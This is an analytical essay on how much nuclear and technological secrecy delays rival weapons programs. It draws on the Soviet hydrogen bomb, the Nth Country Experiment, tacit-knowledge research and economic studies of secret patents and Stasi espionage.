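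A Soviet physics journal printed a translation of Hirsch and Mathews's article in May 1991, hoping that Soviet weapons scientists would respond. The response took five years, partly because of security restrictions. Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov then gave the builders' own history in *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb* (1996). Soviet weapons scientists have said that their fallout monitoring in 1952 was too poor to get anything useful from the Mike test. The admission is embarrassing, which makes it more credible, but it also protects their claim to have invented the bomb themselves.

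Documents from the time are better evidence, because the people who wrote them were not defending themselves against Hirsch and Mathews. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation about a memo to Georgy Malenkov, who became prime minister when Stalin died in March 1953. The memo's writers thought the Americans had tested something thermonuclear, but they weren't sure and gave no yield. Scientists who had found the signs of extreme compression in Mike's debris would have been sure that the device was thermonuclear.

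The second document is a letter that Kurchatov, Khariton and two senior officials sent to the party leadership in early November 1955 to settle the date of the test. They wrote that they wanted to try a new principle. They said they did not know whether the Americans had thought of it, but considered it probable given the power of the American tests. Holloway concludes that the Soviets came up with the design themselves. The letter was secret and its readers controlled the intelligence services, so the writers would have gained little by hiding anything they had learned from American debris. Wellerstein and Geist also point to Soviet uncertainty about the American design, but they probably rely on the same letter, so their agreement with Holloway adds little on this point.

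The case for independence is still incomplete. By the spring of 1954 the Soviets were flying aircraft to collect fallout, and they sampled debris from Bravo, an American test on 1 March. Holloway thinks Bravo prompted them to find the new design, though they did not analyze the debris for clues to it. The two-stage idea can't have come from Bravo, because the January memo was written before the test. But the designers at first expected a shock wave to provide the compression and only later turned to radiation, and the dates alone don't rule out that Bravo had some influence on that change.

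Even without debris, the Soviets learned from the tests that bombs of many megatons were possible. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, thought it very probable that they would have built such bombs "very much later" if the United States had not tested. York's claim is about testing, and secrecy about the design could not have hidden an explosion of that size.

The papers the Soviets received from Fuchs in 1948 described a version of radiation implosion that he had worked on with John von Neumann in 1946, meant only for igniting the classical Super. De Geer (2018), in *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, points out that both countries then had compression, staging and radiation implosion available for years without combining them. Teller was attached to the classical Super and Sakharov to the Layer Cake. The Americans took about five years to see how the idea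 could be used, and the Soviets took six after receiving it. The Soviets might have found the design in 1954 even without Fuchs's papers.

Bethe gave Hirsch and Mathews Britain as an example of a country that did learn from fallout. He said the British had told him in 1960 that they got the idea of compression from debris the Americans had shared from the 1955 Soviet test. He thought they too had needed about three years. But Britain tested a hydrogen bomb of more than a megaton in November 1957, two years after the Soviet test, so either the British worked faster than Bethe remembered or they already had part of the answer. Bethe also noticed that France, which received no debris from the Americans, took far longer than China to get from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, and he could not explain how China had done it so quickly.

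### Britain and the Soviet Union

Britain's first atomic bomb looks like a good test of how much prior knowledge helped a weapons program. About twenty scientists from the British mission had worked at Los Alamos, including William Penney, who went on to lead the design of the British bomb, and Fuchs, who worked at the British atomic research center at Harwell until his arrest. Congress ended most cooperation in 1946, but these scientists still had the knowledge they had gained. A small group of ministers decided in January 1947 to build a bomb, and Britain tested one off the coast of Western Australia on 3 October 1952.

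| | Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | January 1947 | August 1945 (crash program) |
| First test | October 1952 | August 1949 |
| Time taken | 69 months | 48 months |
| Knowledge of the American bomb | People who had helped to design it | Stolen descriptions and drawings |
| Uranium | A share of what the Combined Development Trust bought | Very little at first |
| Priority | One of many claims on a country short of money, steel and labor | First claim on the country's resources |
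| Workforce | Hired workers | Hundreds of thousands of people, many of them prisoners |

Britain knew more about the bomb than the Soviet Union did and had better access to ore, but its program took 21 months longer. A good design and a supply of uranium were therefore not enough to make a program fast. The most likely explanation is that Britain gave its program lower priority, since the government depended on American and Canadian loans and had to rebuild housing.

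The starting dates are not equivalent, so the 21 months don't measure priority either. British ministers had approved a reactor to make plutonium in December 1945, and the program took nearly seven years from then. The Soviet program could also be dated from earlier, since Kurchatov's laboratory had existed since 1943. The British mission at Los Alamos had learned about the bomb itself, but British scientists had played almost no part in the plutonium reactors at Hanford. Britain's first production reactor did not start until October 1950, and the plutonium for the test was ready only shortly before it. If plutonium set the date in Britain as it did in the Soviet Union, the Los Alamos veterans may have saved years of design work but hardly brought the first test forward.

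Measuring how much the Los Alamos veterans' knowledge helped Britain would require a comparison with a hypothetical Britain that had the same budget and reactors but no Los Alamos veterans. The Soviet Union differs from this hypothetical Britain in almost every respect.

### Small teams and gas centrifuges

Far more countries have built gas centrifuges than bombs. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope drifts toward the wall, and engineers draw off gas enriched in the lighter one. The Manhattan Project gave up on the method. In *Zippe's Centrifuges*, Wellerstein (2012) recommends the work of R. Scott Kemp, who traced how this almost abandoned technology became the main worry about the spread of nuclear weapons.

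The Zippe centrifuge is named after Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who worked on centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union. Between 1958 and 1960 he rebuilt the Soviet design at the University of Virginia, and an unclassified report described the results. The United States and other governments then made centrifuge research secret. By then anyone could read how a basic centrifuge worked, so secrecy could mainly protect improvements to it.

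Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly all countries could build this basic design, even without foreign help. Kemp examined 21 centrifuge programs, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), and MIT News reports his finding that today's technology controls would not have stopped past programs. Kemp estimates, in a passage quoted in Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million. By comparison, the wartime American enrichment effort used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit.

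Keeping the basic centrifuge design secret can delay a country by no more than the time a small team needs to develop it alone. Zippe took about two years at Virginia, but he had built the machine before, so a team of beginners should need longer. Export controls are similarly limited if engineers can make simple centrifuges from ordinary materials. Kemp concludes that institutions built around controlling technology may no longer be adequate, and that governments may have to address countries' motives for wanting a bomb.

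Controls may slow countries down even if they stop none of them. Estimating the delay would require comparing how long programs with and without help took to build a plant with thousands of centrifuges, not just a first working machine. An average over only the programs that succeeded would underestimate how long a country starting out should expect to take to master the centrifuge. Iraq, for example, tried centrifuges and several other enrichment methods between 1981 and 1991 and failed to produce highly enriched uranium with them.

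### Statistical studies of proliferation

Political scientists have tried to keep the peculiarities of single countries from skewing their results by studying all countries together. In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) asked whether countries that received sensitive nuclear help were more likely to get nuclear weapons. Kroenig defined sensitive help as help designing a bomb, a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help building plants that can make such material. The data cover 156 countries from 1945 to 2000, with one entry per country per year, and the main analysis uses 5,901 entries.

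Kroenig used a hazard model. The hazard is the chance that a country gets the bomb in a given year if it has not done so already. The model assumes that each factor multiplies this chance by a fixed amount:

hazard with help = hazard without help × e^b

Kroenig estimated the value of *b* that best fits the record after allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and other factors. His estimate was 2.093, which makes the hazard about eight times as high for a country that has received help. Among the 18 countries that had weapons programs, the estimate was 1.478, which makes it a little over four times as high. The second figure is more relevant to estimating delay because it leaves out countries that never tried.

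Neither figure can be read directly as years saved, because that depends on how likely the country was to get the bomb without help. A country with a steady 2 percent chance each year would wait 50 years on average. Multiplying that chance by 4.4 cuts the wait to about 11 years, a saving of about 39. If the country instead starts with a 20 percent chance, the same multiplication cuts the wait from 5 years to a little over one, a saving of about 4. The model also does not distinguish well between help that brings a bomb forward and help that lets a country build one it would never have had.

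The estimates rest on very few cases. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and only three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive help. Kroenig reports that dropping any one of the three left the result statistically significant, but dropping any two did not. For the 18 countries with programs, the standard error implies that help could have multiplied the hazard of acquisition by anywhere from about 1.1 to 17.

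Dates are uncertain as well. A bomb test gives a clear finishing date, but for Israel and Pakistan Kroenig had to use the year in which they were thought to have assembled a bomb. By Kroenig's dates, China got the bomb six years after it first received help, Israel eight and Pakistan sixteen. Pakistan's figure is counted from French help in 1974. Counted from the Chinese help that began in 1981, which included a bomb design, it would be nine. Kroenig tried other finishing dates and found much the same result, but the start of a secret weapons program is harder to date than its end. Studies also differ in the outcome they explain. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* counts a country that merely pursues nuclear weapons as a case of proliferation, whereas Kroenig counts only those that acquire them.

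Some programs and transfers may also be missing from the data. Kroenig required two sources for each case of help and argued that secret transfers are usually discovered within a few years. This is a reasonable guess, but it is based on known transfers. South Africa did not admit building bombs until 1993, after it had dismantled them, and a country that gave up at an earlier stage could have left much less evidence.

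A harder problem is that suppliers choose whom to help. Kroenig found in *Exporting the Bomb* that suppliers' strategic interests largely explain who gets help, and that suppliers tend to help countries with which they share an enemy. A country with a dangerous enemy probably wants a bomb more than most and would work harder for one even without help. Kroenig tried to correct for this by comparing recipients with similar countries that had received nothing, and the estimated effect grew to nearly thirteen times. But he could match countries only on things in the data, such as income and rivalries, and not on how determined their leaders were.

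*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) describes the spread of nuclear weapons as the result of a contest among suppliers, buyers and "thwarters", chiefly the United States and the Soviet Union, which tried to block the trade. A country may have obtained help because the thwarters could not or would not stop it, and the same freedom would have helped it finish the bomb. Some of the speed that the model attributes to help could therefore be due to weak opposition.

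The category of help is too broad to isolate the effect of secrecy. France gave Israel a bomb design but also built it a reactor and a plutonium extraction plant, and the model estimates a single effect for all of this. The category also leaves out help that no government meant to give. The Soviet Union and Britain both count as countries that received no sensitive assistance, although the Soviet Union had drawings from Fuchs and Britain employed him. If this knowledge sped up their programs, comparing other countries with them understates the effect of help.

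## Trials of what outsiders can design from public information

Comparisons between countries mix the effects of secrecy with those of money, ore and political will. In 1964 a weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, set up a trial that excluded these other factors. It asked a few young physicists to design an atomic bomb without access to classified documents. The laboratory called the trial the Nth Country Experiment, after American analysts' term for whichever country would get the bomb next.

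### The Nth Country Experiment

*Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) describes how the experiment worked. James Frank, a weapons designer at Livermore, helped to run it. David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished doctorates in physics, began working on the design half-time in May 1964. Robert Selden, an Army officer with a doctorate, joined full-time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. None of them had worked on anything close to weapons, and Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics. When Selden interviewed for the post, he tried to show off all the nuclear physics he knew and thought it strange that the interviewer didn't seem to mind how little it was.

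The three designers could read anything unclassified. They could also ask for calculations and experiments, but they had to state in writing exactly what they wanted, and a committee of laboratory staff replied in writing. Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969) explain in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* that the laboratory used written exchanges to prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". At least one of the experiments was hypothetical, so the staff presumably worked out what the result would have been. The staff could use only techniques from the open literature in any experiments. They answered questions correctly but never volunteered anything, even when the answer would not help the designers.

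The designers worked inside a weapons laboratory, so they might have picked up hints there. They kept a list of possible leaks, including the buildings they had entered and a colleague's odd paperweight. Once, a secretary rushed to collect seminar notices that someone had sent out before they were declassified. The designers concluded that the seminar's subject must be important, but they were already looking into it. They said their visits to other buildings had taught them nothing useful.

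The laboratory expected the work to take a year. The designers had a complete first design in December 1965 and submitted their final one in September 1966. They spent about three person-years over two and a half years, almost half of it on reports and other documentation. They kept underestimating how long the last stage would take, and wrote that they would have submitted an earlier design if they had known. They also thought they could have designed a uranium bomb much sooner. They chose plutonium partly because it was the more interesting problem. Two Livermore physicists who reviewed the work remarked that a real government might have cared more about quick results.

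The experiment ended on 10 April 1967 with a hypothetical test of a bomb that nobody built. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, Frank told Dobson that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. An internal State Department announcement called the design workable. But the two reviewers, using computer programs that the designers did not have, calculated different figures and thought the designers had no good reason to be confident about the size of the explosion.

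The US Energy Department still withholds most of the technical conclusions, so outsiders have to trust the laboratory's assessment. That assessment is fairly credible, because a laboratory that worked so hard to guard its secrets had little reason to exaggerate how well three beginners could do without them.

### What the result says about delay

The experiment doesn't measure how much time the secret documents would have saved, because Livermore did not time a second team that had them. The documents could have saved this team at most the two and a half years it spent on the design. A government in a hurry could have lowered that maximum by employing the designers full-time and asking for fewer reports. Three people working full-time could have put in the same hours in one year.

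The delay to a finished bomb could have been shorter still, because designers can work while others produce the plutonium. A plutonium production complex would cost about $60 million and need several hundred people to run it, according to a Livermore estimate. Britain took nearly seven years from approving a reactor to testing a bomb. A country on that schedule could have had its three designers start four years late without delaying the test, if the rest of the work went as smoothly as the experiment assumed.

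That is a large assumption, because the experiment left out most of what a weapons program does:

| Step | In the experiment | In a real program |
|---|---|---|
| Working out a design | Three physicists used open literature | Much the same |
| Experiments and large calculations | Senior Livermore staff answered requests | A new team has to learn how to do them |
| Producing plutonium | Left out | Mines, reactors and chemical plants |
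| Making the parts | The rules allowed any material in any shape | Skilled workers, with much trial and error |
| Organization | A small committee | Thousands of people and a government willing to pay them |

The designers had to think of the right questions for experiments, but weapons laboratory staff who knew how to get reliable results answered them. An Nth country's staff might have taken months over a measurement and still got it wrong. On the other hand, having to make requests in writing slowed the designers down. They put off some requests for fear of looking foolish, and Frank noted that they never got to defend their ideas in front of other specialists.

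When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, and placed the participants in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. Most governments that could afford a reactor could probably find three people as good, but a small group without a government behind it might not.

The result also does not apply to 1945. The Livermore designers had computers and about twenty years of publications on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors that were not available to Khariton's team when it received the American drawings. The designers declined to compare their technical progress with that of wartime Los Alamos. The experiment tested only the design secrecy that remained in the mid-1960s, after much had already become public. The same secrets could have helped a team much more if it had started twenty years earlier.

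### The Progressive's hydrogen bomb

The Livermore designers saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing it, although they admitted they had felt much the same about the atomic bomb at the start. In 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, tried to find out how a hydrogen bomb works and wrote an article about it for The Progressive, a political magazine. He said all his information came from unclassified sources, but the government went to court to block publication.

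In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren 1979), Judge Robert Warren barred the magazine from publishing the technical parts of an article. He thought the article could let a medium-sized country "move faster" by sparing it blind alleys. He did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, since a country would still need a large, sophisticated industry to build the bomb. His argument was about delay, but he didn't estimate how long a delay the secret provided.

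He did give an example of how long one missing idea can delay research. In the late 1930s, French physicists working on the chain reaction did not fully account for the fact that neutrons from one fission can cause further fissions. According to an article submitted to the court, nuclear physicists took about a year to notice. The example makes it plausible that a single concept could save a program a year, but it doesn't show that Morland's article contained such a concept.

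Warren also pointed out that only five countries had hydrogen bombs about 26 years after the first American one. This is weak evidence that the idea was hard to find, because a country also needs an atomic bomb, a large industry and a reason to want a bigger bomb, and few countries had all three.

Experts disagreed about whether the secret was already public. Hans Bethe swore that the concepts in Morland's article did not appear in the public literature. Physicists at the Argonne National Laboratory then wrote to a senator listing published sources that they said revealed the secret. The Energy Department classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. After another letter appeared in the press, the government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November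 1979.

Both sides could have been partly right. The pieces may all have been in print without any publication putting them together, and a reader had to know which ones mattered. Warren credited Morland with this skill. A physicist who already knows the answer can easily find the pieces in a library, but an outsider has to guess and can't be sure the guess is right. The lawsuit made guessing easier because it in effect confirmed some of Morland's conclusions.

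The Morland case is much weaker evidence than the Livermore experiment. Nobody controlled what Morland read or whom he talked to. He explained how the hydrogen bomb worked, while the Livermore team specified a bomb in enough detail for a machine shop to make it. Some of the material that other people found was public only by accident, including a 1956 technical report that had been declassified by mistake, which a student working for the American Civil Liberties Union found on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. The affair makes it likely that a persistent outsider could work out the general idea of the hydrogen bomb by 1979, but it does not show how much sooner anyone could have built one as a result.

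### Skills that documents do not teach

MacKenzie and Spinardi, two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, made the best-known argument that written information is of limited use to a country trying to build a nuclear bomb. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they argued that the work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and can't fully write down, as with riding a bicycle, the standard example. If every experienced designer died without training a successor, they argued, a later generation would have to partly reinvent the bomb, even with all the textbooks.

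The article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), draws on the history of Los Alamos, interviews with designers, and the experience of countries that tried to copy a bomb. In May 1942 Oppenheimer thought that three experienced people and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000. Many of the hardest problems had turned out to be practical, such as casting explosives without cracks and learning to work with plutonium.

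The sociologists also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of American weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that even the best computer programs could not replace judgment, which they had acquired by working beside older colleagues and seeing test results. Some had a motive for saying so, because the United States was considering a permanent ban on nuclear testing and many designers opposed it. But the few who favored a ban did not deny that judgment mattered.

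Countries that copied a bomb still found it hard to build. In the Soviet Union, officials wondered why Khariton needed as many as 70 people for his design bureau, and he ended up needing many times that number. British veterans of Los Alamos wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the laboratory's work. They had to repeat much of it because they knew what the parts should be like but not always how to make them. Pakistan reportedly received a tested bomb design from China and still took several years to master it. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, Dennis judges that the design hardly sped up Pakistan's program, and calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper.

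The delay caused by design work can't be measured from these histories. Nearly all the countries were also producing their own plutonium or enriched uranium, so a copy might have taken five years because the designers were relearning their craft or because the material wasn't ready. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this and decline to estimate how many months or years the design work took.

When Livermore opened in 1952, it had access to what Los Alamos had written down and could draw on the national stock of bomb material. Its first two tests, in 1953, both failed, and one left the tower that held the bomb standing. Neither secrecy nor a shortage of material can explain these failures. But the laboratory had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos and was trying out an unusual material, so the failures may have come from ambition as much as inexperience. By contrast, the first tests of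 other countries all seem to have worked, which MacKenzie and Spinardi concede is evidence against a strong version of their argument. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they also accept that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device fairly quickly.

### Biological weapons programs

The evidence from biological weapons programs is in one way more telling, because a shortage of material explains less of their difficulties. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, found that the same intangible obstacles held back large state programs and smaller ones, such as South Africa's and that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. A later book of the same title, which draws on archives and interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists, concludes that such programs rarely achieved the results their sponsors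 expected, however much they spent. Living organisms are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably, so a written procedure may work for one team and fail for another.

Experience in civilian biology did not easily carry over to weapons, according to a summary by George Mason University (2024), where Ben Ouagrham-Gormley teaches. Much of the difficulty came from how scientists share methods and learn from each other. The difficulty was greater in covert programs because they restricted who could talk to whom. Groves had expected secrecy to slow the Soviet bomb in the same way, and Beria's refusal to show documents to Tamm's group is an example.

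These cases show that programs with money and trained staff could stall, but not that missing skills were the only reason. Bad management could cause many of the same problems, and it is hard to separate from a failure to share knowledge. "Expected results" is also an uneven standard, because a program that fell short of a dictator's demands might still have made something dangerous.

### Why both findings can be true

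The Livermore experiment and the histories of tacit knowledge mostly cover different steps. In the experiment, three physicists with a good library could produce a credible design on paper, so Oppenheimer's guess about the theoretical work was not so far off, at least for people with another twenty years of literature. But the experiment left out most of the practical work done at Los Alamos, because its rules allowed any material in any shape and its senior staff answered the physicists' questions.

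The Livermore experiment and MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews both bear on the judgment involved in design. The three Livermore physicists had no experienced designer to teach them and still succeeded, so textbooks and calculation must have been enough to replace most of that judgment for a basic bomb of this kind. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees had mostly worked on more sophisticated weapons, which leave less room for error.

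Both kinds of evidence suggest that keeping documents secret delays a weapons program less than it appears to. If a team needs three years to learn a craft that nobody can write down, it will need those three years even if its rival publishes everything, so none of that time counts as delay caused by secrecy.

The history of cyclotrons, early particle accelerators, is close to direct evidence that publications alone were often not enough to build a complex machine. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on how cyclotrons worked. Dennis writes that other laboratories in the 1930s still often failed to build one without help from one of his students. Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists of the time, brought in a Berkeley graduate to be sure of success.

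Such barriers can weaken over time. Early users of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, relied on the one technician in each laboratory who could get it to work, while later users could buy a machine. But Iraq bought a lot of advanced machinery for its bomb program and was still short of people with the skills to use it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley similarly argues that new biological tools and AI demand new expertise. Researchers have since begun to test this claim in randomized trials.

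Secrecy can cause delay when it keeps skilled people from teaching others. A government that publishes its reports but forbids its engineers to work abroad could slow a rival more than one that does the reverse. Dennis mentions reports that Iran brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers about detonators. If those reports are right, Iranian officials evidently thought hiring a teacher would save time.

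## Natural experiments with secret patents, stolen technology and closed science

The Livermore experiment tested one small team on one design. Economists have looked for the effects of secrecy across thousands of inventions by using natural experiments, in which an event exposes some people or fields to secrecy but not other, similar ones. Four of these studies give stronger evidence of cause and effect than any comparison between nuclear programs, because each has a reasonable comparison group. However, they bear much less directly on how many months a secret delays a weapon.

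### The break in scientific exchange after 1914

The First World War cut scientists in the Allied countries off from their colleagues in the Central countries, chiefly Germany and Austria-Hungary. A boycott of Central scientists then prolonged the break, which Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger date from 1914 to 1926.

Scientists who cite the newest and best research tend to produce better work, but that doesn't prove that reading it helped them. On an LSE blog, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger give the example of the physicists behind the quantum revolution, who may simply have been brilliant people citing one another. The wartime break helps with this problem because it changed what scientists could read for reasons unrelated to their talent. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, the three economists compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had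 relied on leading research from home.

They compared how much each group's output changed, a method called difference-in-differences. A small example with invented numbers shows why it is better than simpler comparisons:

| Papers per scientist per year (invented) | Before the break | After the break | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on research from abroad | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| Relied on research from home | 8 | 7 | −1 |

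After the break, the first group publishes one paper a year less than the second. That understates the damage, because it used to publish two more. The first group's own record shows a loss of four papers, which overstates the damage, because the war disrupted everybody's work. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second group's change from the first group's:

(6 − 10) − (7 − 8) = −3

Losing foreign research reduced the first group's output by an estimated three papers a year. This estimate assumes that, without the break, the group's output would have fallen from ten papers a year to nine, since the second group's output also fell by one. The figure of nine is counterfactual, like the date of a Soviet test without secrecy, but here the second group gives some basis for estimating it.

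Scientists who had relied on foreign research became less productive when they could no longer read it. They also introduced fewer new scientific terms, and fewer terms that later appeared in patents. The loss depended heavily on the quality of the research. Iaria and colleagues found that productivity fell twice as much for scientists who had relied on the top 1 percent of research as for those who had relied on the top 3 percent.

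The assumption could fail if the war hurt internationally minded scientists in some other way. Besides journals, they lost visits, students and collaborators abroad, and much of what scientists learn from colleagues never appears in print. The study therefore measures the effect of closing off a whole scientific community, which is a broader restriction than classifying a document.

### American patents in the Second World War

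Secret patents come closer to that case. In July 1940 Congress allowed the US Patent Office to order inventors to keep their inventions secret. Inventors who disobeyed risked losing their patent rights, and from 1941 they also faced a fine or up to two years in prison. The office issued more than 11,000 orders during the war, on everything from radar to synthetic rubber. On 30 November 1945 it lifted nearly all the orders still in force.

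In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) asked whether this secrecy reduced later inventions that built on the secret ones. He measured these later inventions by citations, the references to earlier patents that examiners record when judging whether an invention is new.

Officials had picked out the important inventions for secrecy, so patents that had been secret went on to collect more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same class and year. A direct comparison would therefore have made secrecy look helpful. Gross instead used the fact that most of the secrecy orders ended together, so an invention submitted in 1940 could stay secret for years, while one submitted in 1945 was secret for a few months at most. He measured the difference between secret and ordinary patents in each year, then how that difference changed between 1940 and 1945.

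The outcome here is whether a patent had attracted any citation by 1979:

| Owners of the patents | Advantage of short secrecy over long, in percentage points | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | −2 to 8 |
| Those without wartime research contracts | 13 | 4 to 22 |
| Wartime research contractors | −2 | −9 to 6 |

Gross found no clear effect of long secrecy on citations across all the patents, but did find one among owners who were not working for the government's wartime research office. This is plausible because the office's contractors could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers, which made their inventions less secret than the orders suggest. Even among the other owners, the effect was clearest for whether a patent received at least one or two citations, and Gross could not detect it at higher thresholds. Long secrecy seems to have mattered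 most for inventions that few people would have built on anyway.

The comparison assumes that officials applied the same standard throughout the war. They ordered secrecy for about 25 percent of the applications they reviewed in 1941 and 40 percent in 1945, so they may have become less selective. That would have made the later secret patents less important and hidden part of the effect. Two checks support Gross's reading, because there is no similar pattern in applications that officials reviewed but left open, or in citations by a patent's own owner, who knew about the invention all along.

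Patents did not have to list citations until February 1947, more than a year after most of the secrecy ended, so the data cannot show how much work secrecy prevented while it was in force. Inventions filed three or four years later cited patents kept secret briefly more than those kept secret longer, but the gap faded for inventions filed after that. Gross interprets this as evidence of a missing generation of follow-on inventions, after which inventors returned to the old ideas.

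Secrecy kept the inventions out of view. Gross traced new technical words from the titles of secret patents and found that their use in other patents and in books did not jump until 1945. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in Du Pont's 1944 and 1946 product catalogs, compared with about a tenth of those from other patents.

The study leaves out the Manhattan Project's patents because they stayed secret after the others were made public. Its results therefore don't cover the inventions most relevant to the bomb.

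### Secrecy orders since 1951

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 continued the system in peacetime. Secrecy orders now last a year, and the government can renew them. In *Do patents enable disclosure?*, De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024) studied patents applied for between 1982 and 2000. Unlike Gross, they could see what happened while the inventions were still secret.

Nobody can cite a patent they haven't seen, so the economists studied citations to the older patents that secret inventions had built on. If hiding an invention stops others from continuing the same line of work, those older patents should attract fewer new citations. The economists compared 505 older patents that had led to an invention kept secret for at least three years with 1,244 that had led to an ordinary published patent. The patents in both groups came from the same technology classes and years, and had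 collected an average of 2.81 citations before the secrecy began.

During the secrecy, patents in the first group received an average of 2.33 further citations, and those in the second received 3.72. After adjusting for other differences, the economists estimate that secrecy reduced citations by 1.35 per patent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.9 to 1.8. They describe this as a 41 percent reduction, using the average for both groups combined as the baseline. Using the average for the patents unaffected by secrecy gives about 36 percent. A statistical model better suited to citation counts gives 29 percent.

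This effect is much larger than the one Gross found across all the patents he studied. The two results are compatible, because Gross compared long secrecy with short secrecy and could count only postwar citations.

The main assumption is that the two groups of older patents would have kept attracting citations at the same rate. The economists tested this with secrecy orders that lasted less than a year. These should have had no effect, because the Patent Office did not publish applications until it granted them, which took longer than a year. They found no significant effect, but so few citations arrived in such short periods that the test could not have ruled out a fall of almost half.

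Another possibility is that the follow-on inventions existed but were secret too. To check this, the economists counted citations from technology classes in which the government had issued no secrecy orders, and these also fell. So did citations from companies that did no research for the Defense Department. This suggests that some of the follow-on work was not done.

They also found that the lost citations were mainly from inventors more than 500 kilometers away, which suggests that people nearby heard about the work in other ways. A foreign rival is even further away, so this would make the result more relevant to weapons. But there were few nearby citations to begin with, and the estimate for them is too imprecise to rule out that they fell by as large a percentage as the distant ones.

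The study did not look at foreign rivals and excluded foreign citations. Gross likewise counted citations in American patents. Both studies mostly measure how much secrecy harmed the country that imposed it, although the orders were meant to keep technology from other countries. The results give some support to Groves's expectation that secrecy would slow the country that practices it, but they don't show how much it slowed other countries.

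### East Germany's stolen technology

In the East German case, the secrets reached a rival state. The foreign intelligence branch of the Stasi, East Germany's ministry for state security, kept a database of the technical information its informants sent from the West. It contains 189,725 items from 1968 to 1989, each with keywords describing it.

Glitz and Meyersson (2017), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used the keywords to assign the items to 16 industries. They then estimated each industry's total factor productivity, the part of its output that the quantity of labor and capital does not explain. West German industries were usually far ahead of East German ones. They tested whether the gap narrowed more over the next three years in industries that had just received more stolen information, allowing for each industry's usual trend. This extends difference-in-differences from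 two groups to many industries receiving different amounts of information.

A one-standard-deviation increase in the information reaching an industry, about 1.4 items per million euros of output, narrowed the gap by 6.9 percentage points. The standard error implies a range of roughly 3 to 11 percentage points. ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been* (2022) reports 7.3 points from the final version of the study.

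The main threat to the result is that the Stasi did not hand out information at random. If it concentrated on industries that the government was already building up, those industries might have caught up without its help. Glitz and Meyersson tried to get around this by using only information from informants who were already in place at the start of the period. Another test used the times when informants stopped reporting. Both approaches gave somewhat larger effects. They also checked that the stolen information did not predict changes in the gap between West Germany and other developed economies, which never received it.

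These checks make it likely that espionage helped, but its total effect is much less certain. The 2017 paper estimated that East Germany's average productivity gap, which was 189 percent in 1989, would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage. The published version, Glitz and Meyersson (2020), estimated that without espionage the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower. If the gap was still 189 percent in that version, it would have been about 44 points larger without espionage, seven times the earlier estimate. The estimated effect of a given amount of information barely changed between the two versions, so most of the difference must come from how the economists used that effect to calculate a total for the whole economy.

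The averages also hide large differences between industries. According to the 2017 paper, the gap in electronics would have been 562 percent without espionage, instead of 416 percent. Most of the benefit came from a small number of high-quality items, and industries already close to the West German level gained most. Espionage also tended to displace East Germany's own research, which a government counting only the stolen documents would miss.

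This estimate measures what East Germany gained from espionage, not how far behind West German secrecy kept it. BSE's *The benefits of industrial espionage* also gives three reasons to doubt how far the estimate applies elsewhere: East Germany had a planned economy, it faced a trade embargo, and spying has changed a great deal since.

### From missing inventions to months of delay

Estimating how long secrecy delayed a weapons program requires a finishing date, and none of the four studies measures one. Someone could try to convert their results into a delay, and the most obvious one to use is the fall in citations found by de Rassenfosse and colleagues, because they compared secrecy with openness.

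Suppose that a program would need *T* months of research if everything were published, and that secrecy reduces the rate of new work by a share *r*. If the research is a chain of steps and each one takes proportionately longer, the delay is

*T* / (1 − *r*) − *T*

If secrecy reduces the pace of research by 41 percent, work that would otherwise take 24 months is delayed by 17 months. If the reduction is 29 percent, the delay is 10 months. The two percentages come from different statistical models, so the choice of model alone changes the estimate by seven months.

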